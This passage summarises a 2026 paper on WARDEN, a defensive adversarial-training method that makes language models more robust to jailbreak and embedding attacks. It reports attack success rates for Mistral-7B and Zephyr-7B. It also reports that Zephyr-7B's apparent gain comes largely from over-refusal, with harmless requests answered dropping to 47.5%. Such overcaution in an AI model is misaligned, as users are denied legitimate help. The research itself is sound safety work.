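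*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) does define an ambiguity set. Its method, WARDEN, first runs an embedding attack on each prompt, then lets an adversary reweight the prompts within a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r around the training data. The worst case has the same log-exponential form as in Birrell and Shen's reweight-and-move problem, except that the temperature includes an extra fixed penalty on reweighting. The best results came with r near 0.1, which for two prompts allows the weights to shift from 50:50 to about 72:28. In practice, the algorithm solves the problem on each small batch, so the ball is around the batch rather than the whole training set.

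Adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered Mistral-7B's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Much of Zephyr-7B's gain may therefore come from refusing more often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in the training data.
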